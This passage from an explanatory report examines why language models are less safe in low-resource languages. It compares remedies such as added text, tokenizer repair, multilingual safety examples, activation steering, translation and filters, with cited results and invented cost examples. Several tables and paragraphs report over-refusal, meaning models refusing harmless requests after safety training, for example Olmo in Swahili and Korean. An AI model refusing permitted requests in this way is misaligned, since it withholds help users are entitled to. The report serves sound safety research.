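Neither study concerned refusals. Experiments on small models may also overstate the tokenizer's share, because the effect of giving a piece of text its own token was much larger in the smallest model that Lesci and colleagues tested than in the largest. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless training changed safety less in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters than in smaller ones, and that the changes didn't match those in smaller models of the same family. A model can also be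 too small to test. The 1.27-billion-parameter models in the tokenizer study scored near chance on some tests of reading and common sense, and models that weak might give mostly irrelevant answers in all eight combinations.

The most useful check would be to repeat four of the combinations in models with about 8 billion parameters: the baseline, added text, added safety examples, and both. In the invented example, text and safety examples together add 10 points more than the sum of their separate gains (80 − 55 − 60 + 45). If this interaction disappeared in the larger models, the shares estimated from the small models would no longer apply, even if text and safety examples each still helped.

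## Which intervention does each cause call for?

Few developers will train 24 models before deciding how to make one safer in Yoruba, so most will judge the cause from signs that are easier to check, such as how a model answers harmless requests or how its tokenizer splits a sentence. The table lists each cause with its sign and remedy. The last two rows cover a failure that several causes can produce and cases where the cause is unknown.

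| Cause | Sign | Remedy | Evidence that it works | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce text | Many irrelevant answers, even to harmless requests; fewer errors in otherwise identical models with more text | More text, then safety training | Better language prediction; no controlled test on refusals | Worse results in other languages |
| Poor or narrow text | Enough text, but mislabelled or mostly scripture | Better labels, more varied sources | Closed an English–French capability gap | Less text left after filtering |
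| Faulty tokenizer | Fertility barely moves as the language's share of text grows | Corrected splitting rule or new vocabulary | Two-thirds fewer tokens per Nepali word; refusals untested | Slightly more tokens in English; retraining |
| Few safety examples | Useful answers to harmless requests, few refusals of harmful ones | Harmful and harmless examples in the language | Large falls in harmful compliance | Over-refusal in some languages; weaker mathematics |
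| Poor annotator coverage | Fluent speakers from the affected group reject the labels | Native raters, reweighting | Different raters produced different models in one experiment; language gaps untested | Slower, more expensive labelling |
| Culture-specific harms | Failures on local requests but not on generic ones | Community definitions of harm | Local names exposed failures that generic terms missed | Disputes over who defines harm |
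| Measurement error | The gap shrinks after native speakers check the test | A better test | Corrections removed most of one mathematics gap | None for the model |
| Harm recognised but not refused | Internal harm scores separate the requests, but refusals are rare | A recalibrated refusal threshold | Better refusals in six languages | Some over-refusal; requires access to activations |
| Unknown | A real gap with no diagnosis | Input translation, multilingual filters | Catch obvious harm | Delay, running costs, lost context |

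### More text, and the cost to other languages

A developer can collect new text, generate it or repeat what already exists. Collecting is slow, and some communities may refuse consent. Generating text by machine translation is faster, but machine-translated prompts often lack the variety and cultural nuance of original writing, according to *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open model for 101 languages.

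Upsampling means repeating scarce text. One common method takes a root of each language's share of the text and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose English has 99 billion tokens and language B has 1 billion. The square roots of 99 and 1 are about 9.95 and 1, so B's share of training rises from 1% to 9.1%. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, B's text appears about nine times, and English gets about 8 billion fewer tokens than it would without upsampling.

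Gamayun's developers tried this method and another that caps the number of repeats on their 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports some benefit for low- and medium-resource languages but substantial losses in high-resource ones. The developers decided against upsampling because they cared more about the high-resource languages. A team with different priorities could have used the same results to justify upsampling.

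Adding languages does not always do this much damage. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the damage more to limited model capacity and the quality and distribution of the data than to the number of languages. Oversampling very low-resource languages hurt performance because it added more noisy text.

A larger model can offset some of the error that comes from adding languages. In the formula that *ATLAS* fits to its experiments, one part of the prediction error is A × K^φ / N^α, where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and A, φ and α are constants estimated from the data. If φ were 0.1 and α were 0.3 (invented values), doubling the number of languages would require 2^(0.1/0.3), or about 1.26, times as many parameters to keep this part of the error the same. A second term covers the amount of data. Text in one language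 can reduce this part of the error for another, so that each language needs less text of its own.

These experiments measured how well models predict text, not how often they refuse harmful requests. Further training can weaken existing refusals, so a developer who adds text should also plan for new safety training.

### Repairing or replacing a tokenizer

Correcting the rule that cuts Nepali words at their vowel signs takes little work if the developer does it before pretraining. The fault is also easy to find, because the developer can calculate the minimum fertility from the splitting rule without training anything.

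Regmi and colleagues tested the same repair in four more languages. Tokens per word fell from 3.36 to 1.32 in Hindi, from 4.73 to 1.50 in Bengali, from 6.85 to 1.77 in Tamil and from 7.48 to 2.11 in Malayalam. English needed 1.6% to 2.4% more tokens because whole words from the other language took up places in the fixed-size vocabulary. A larger vocabulary would probably reduce this increase. The Nepali repair also raised the number of tokens per English word, but the repaired model still predicted English 1.8% better than the faulty one after the same number of training tokens, probably because those tokens covered more text overall.

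An existing model is harder to fix. It has learned a separate set of numbers for each token, so it can't use new tokens until it has trained on them. Developers can extend the vocabulary and continue pretraining, or replace the tokenizer and pretrain from scratch. Extending the vocabulary won't help if the faulty rule remains.

No one has shown that repairing a tokenizer makes a model refuse more harmful requests in Nepali. Wolf and colleagues studied the narrower problem of refusals that change with how a request is split into tokens. They found that extra training made refusals more stable but somewhat reduced accuracy on other tasks.

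### Safety examples in 44 languages

The evidence for adding safety examples is much better. Neuwinger and colleagues trained four open models in 44 languages on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers. Harmful requests made up 10.5% of the training mixture, harmless ones 16%, and general instruction data the other 73.5%. A second stage trained each model to prefer the better of two answers. In the set built for Apertus-8B, 91% of these pairs concerned harmless requests, so this stage mostly taught the model when not to refuse.

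The table gives average HarmBench rates in languages other than English, in percent, before training, after the first stage and after the second. The last column gives the score on a school mathematics test before training and after both stages.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
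| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Harmful compliance fell in all four models. Over-refusal also fell in both Apertus models, but it rose in Olmo. On the WildGuardMix requests, Olmo complied with 12.9 points more harmful requests outside English than in English before training, and training cut this gap to 0.7 points. But its over-refusal rate went from 9.8 points lower outside English to 4.8 points higher, a change that an evaluation using only harmful requests would miss.

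The averages also conceal some bad results in particular languages:

| Model and language | Harmful compliance before → after | Over-refusal before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, Korean | 38.6 → 2.8 | 1.1 → 36.2 |
| Olmo, Swahili | 20.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 45.1 |
| Olmo, Amharic | 5.8 → 23.1 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
| Apertus-8B, Yoruba | 26.7 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 27.3 |
| Apertus-8B, Zulu | 12.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 0.0 |
| Llama, Vietnamese | 5.8 → 1.2 | 14.5 → 1.9 |

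Olmo became much less safe in Amharic even though the training data included Amharic examples. Many of its answers before training may have been irrelevant, in which case training could have taught it to answer Amharic requests without teaching it to refuse the harmful ones. The training data included no Zulu examples, and Apertus improved much less in Zulu than it did on average.

The general instruction data helped limit over-refusal. The original Apertus-8B, which had no instruction training, refused 38.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions after the team trained it on safety data alone, but 4.6% after training on the full mixture. *Who Bridges Safety?* offers another way to limit over-refusal, by training the parts of a model that handle safety in several languages. The model then refused harmless requests about as often as it had before this training.

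The choice of harmless requests also affects how much over-refusal a test finds. After both stages, Llama refused 5.3% of the matched harmless requests outside English, barely more than before. On OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal test, its refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although the team's judge considered about a fifth of those requests harmful. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tests safety training in Hausa with 200 harmless requests from a general collection. Tests that use ordinary requests like these may miss over-refusal that appears only when a harmless request resembles a harmful one.

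### Where the 78–89% figure comes from

Lucas and colleagues recommend building safety into pretraining, and say that safety context distillation reduces harm by 78–89% when developers use it at that stage. They cite *Aya Model* for this figure, but in that paper Üstün and colleagues applied the technique during instruction training, after the model had finished pretraining.

One team first instructed an early version of its model to answer safely and recorded the model's refusals of harmful requests. The team then trained the final model on the same requests and refusals without the instruction, so that it would learn to refuse unprompted. These examples made up 3% of the training mixture.

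Human judges assessed answers to 120 harmful requests in each of English, Arabic and Hindi. The share of harmful answers fell from 89–90% to 4–11%. If the quoted range is in percentage points, its lower end matches the drop in Hindi, from about 89% to 11%, but its upper end is too high, because a fall from 90% to 4% is only 86 points.

Lucas and colleagues list a 78% reduction in harmful answers for low-resource languages, but people judged answers in only three languages, all of which Üstün and colleagues class as higher-resourced. The evidence for low-resource languages comes from GPT-4's judgements. In Scottish Gaelic, for example, harmful answers fell from 71% to about 10%. This large improvement came from training after pretraining, which should achieve little if the pretraining-bottleneck hypothesis is right. However, the base model was pretrained on text in all 101 languages, so the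 result doesn't show that later training would work in a language missing from pretraining. The safety training lowered scores on general benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

Other researchers have tried safety training during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer context and added examples of refusals. The success rate of attempts to provoke harmful answers fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that the resulting model also refused harmless requests, including one for a nappy advertisement. That paper's own method, which adds safety reflections to pretraining, cut the attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in another version, before any later training.

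The timing of the intervention matters too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models were safest under ordinary use when the interventions began in the middle of pretraining, but that an early start worked best with a special method of generating answers. Intervening during pretraining may also reduce general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found an average loss of 2 to 4 points on benchmarks, though the cost of pretraining prevented the researchers from measuring how much of this was chance. These overall results make pretraining a promising place to add safety data, but they don't show that doing so narrows the gap between languages.

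### Recruiting raters and defining harm

Recruiting native raters on a large scale is possible. 2,997 people from 110 countries contributed to the Aya project's collection of 204,000 requests and answers in 65 languages. These were general instructions, not safety labels, and the work took a year. Lucas and colleagues mention power cuts, civil conflict and missing postal services among the obstacles to taking part.

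Reweighting an existing pool of raters is cheaper, but the pool must already include some raters from each affected group. Neither remedy settles what the raters should count as harmful. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) measures the effect of safety training separately for "global" harms, which most societies recognise, and "local" harms, which depend on culture or history. Lucas and colleagues propose common rules for global harms and community definitions for local ones. They also propose letting communities define which harmless requests a model should answer, to prevent a government or company from presenting censorship as safety.

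Members of a community may disagree about its rules, so a developer has to decide who speaks for it. Communities also need the right to refuse. Lucas and colleagues cite Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data. A developer could follow that example by offering separate consent for research and commercial use.

### Moving the refusal threshold

Some models seem to detect harm in a language but produce too weak a signal to trigger a refusal. In the earlier invented example, harmful requests in language B score about 1, but the model refuses only above 5. A developer could set a new threshold for B near 0.5 and strengthen the signal for requests that score above it.

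*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026) describes a similar method that doesn't change the models' weights. The method trains a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages and uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to help set its threshold. If the classifier labels a request harmful, the method strengthens the harm signal. Otherwise, it removes the signal.

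The measure is refusal selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The table shows averages across three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are older steering methods that received the same examples.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
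| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| New method | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The new method scored 54.5, about 20 points higher than no steering, which is a fairer comparison than AdaSteer's 6.8. CAST achieved no net gain. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama-3.1-8B. Its selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 when the classifier used only high-resource examples, but rose to 41.5 when the classifier also used 64 target-language examples.

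The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that still got through as harmless, so a better classifier might catch them. In Qwen2.5-7B, 68% of the requests that still got through had been labelled harmful and the method had strengthened the signal, so a better threshold can't fix those failures.

Steering added only 0.7% to 2.2% to generation time and hardly changed accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test. But steering requires access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial models don't have. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, so steering would probably be less selective on harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

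### Translation and filters

A developer who doesn't know the cause of a gap can translate each request into English, have the model answer in English and translate the answer back. This avoids the model's weakness in the original language, whatever produced it. It works poorly where the translator is weak, often in the same low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues also object that translation adds delay and cost, can remove the context needed to judge harm, and gives attackers another component to exploit.

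A multilingual filter can block harmful requests or answers without translating them, but it may work less well in some languages than in others. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests in English and 30% in language B, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in B. The rates fall to 0.5% and 12%. The gap between the languages shrinks from 25 percentage points to 11.5, but harmful answers go from six times as common in B as in English to 24 times.

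A filter's accuracy gap can also narrow because the filter gets worse for everyone. In the dialect experiment by Lucas and colleagues, giving the filters eight worked examples cut the average gap from 15.7 points to 1.8. But accuracy in standard American English fell from 82.8% to 67.7%, which puts the dialect average at about 66%, slightly lower than before. Fine-tuning avoided this problem.

### A working remedy does not prove the cause

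Translation into English could help a model that had seen too little Yoruba, had a bad Yoruba tokenizer or had no Yoruba safety examples. If it worked, we would therefore learn almost nothing about which of these caused the gap.

A remedy that fails can be more informative than one that works, if it changed what it was meant to change. The extra Nepali text that failed to lower fertility met this condition, but the few thousand sentences per language added to Llama 2 did not.

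### Cost per point

The largest cause of a gap may also be the most expensive to change. Suppose a developer estimates the following for one language. The figures are invented, and each row assumes the developer buys only that remedy.

| Remedy | Cost over three years | Fall in harmful compliance | Rise in over-refusal | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text and retraining | $900,000 | 18 points | 0 points | $50,000 |
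| New tokenizer and retraining | $400,000 | 4 points | 0 points | $100,000 |
| Checked safety examples | $80,000 | 8 points | 4 points | $10,000 |
| Input translation | $72,000 | 12 points | 3 points | $6,000 |
| Steering | $6,000 | 6 points | 3 points | $1,000 |

More text would reduce harmful compliance the most, but each point of reduction costs 50 times as much as with steering. A developer with $100,000 could afford both steering and safety examples, which together would cut harmful compliance by 14 points if their effects added up. The effects might instead overlap or reinforce each other, so it would be wise to measure again after applying the first.

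Timing can change the order. If $350,000 of the cost in each of the first two rows pays for the same pretraining run, a developer who is already retraining with more text can add the new tokenizer for $50,000, or $12,500 per point instead of $100,000. More text and a better tokenizer also make a model more useful in the language, so charging their whole cost to safety would be unfair.

The last column doesn't reflect the downside of over-refusal. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests are harmful. Steering would prevent 0.6 harmful answers per 1,000 requests but refuse about 30 more harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each harmful answer it prevents. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers help people make weapons, but not if they contain mild insults.
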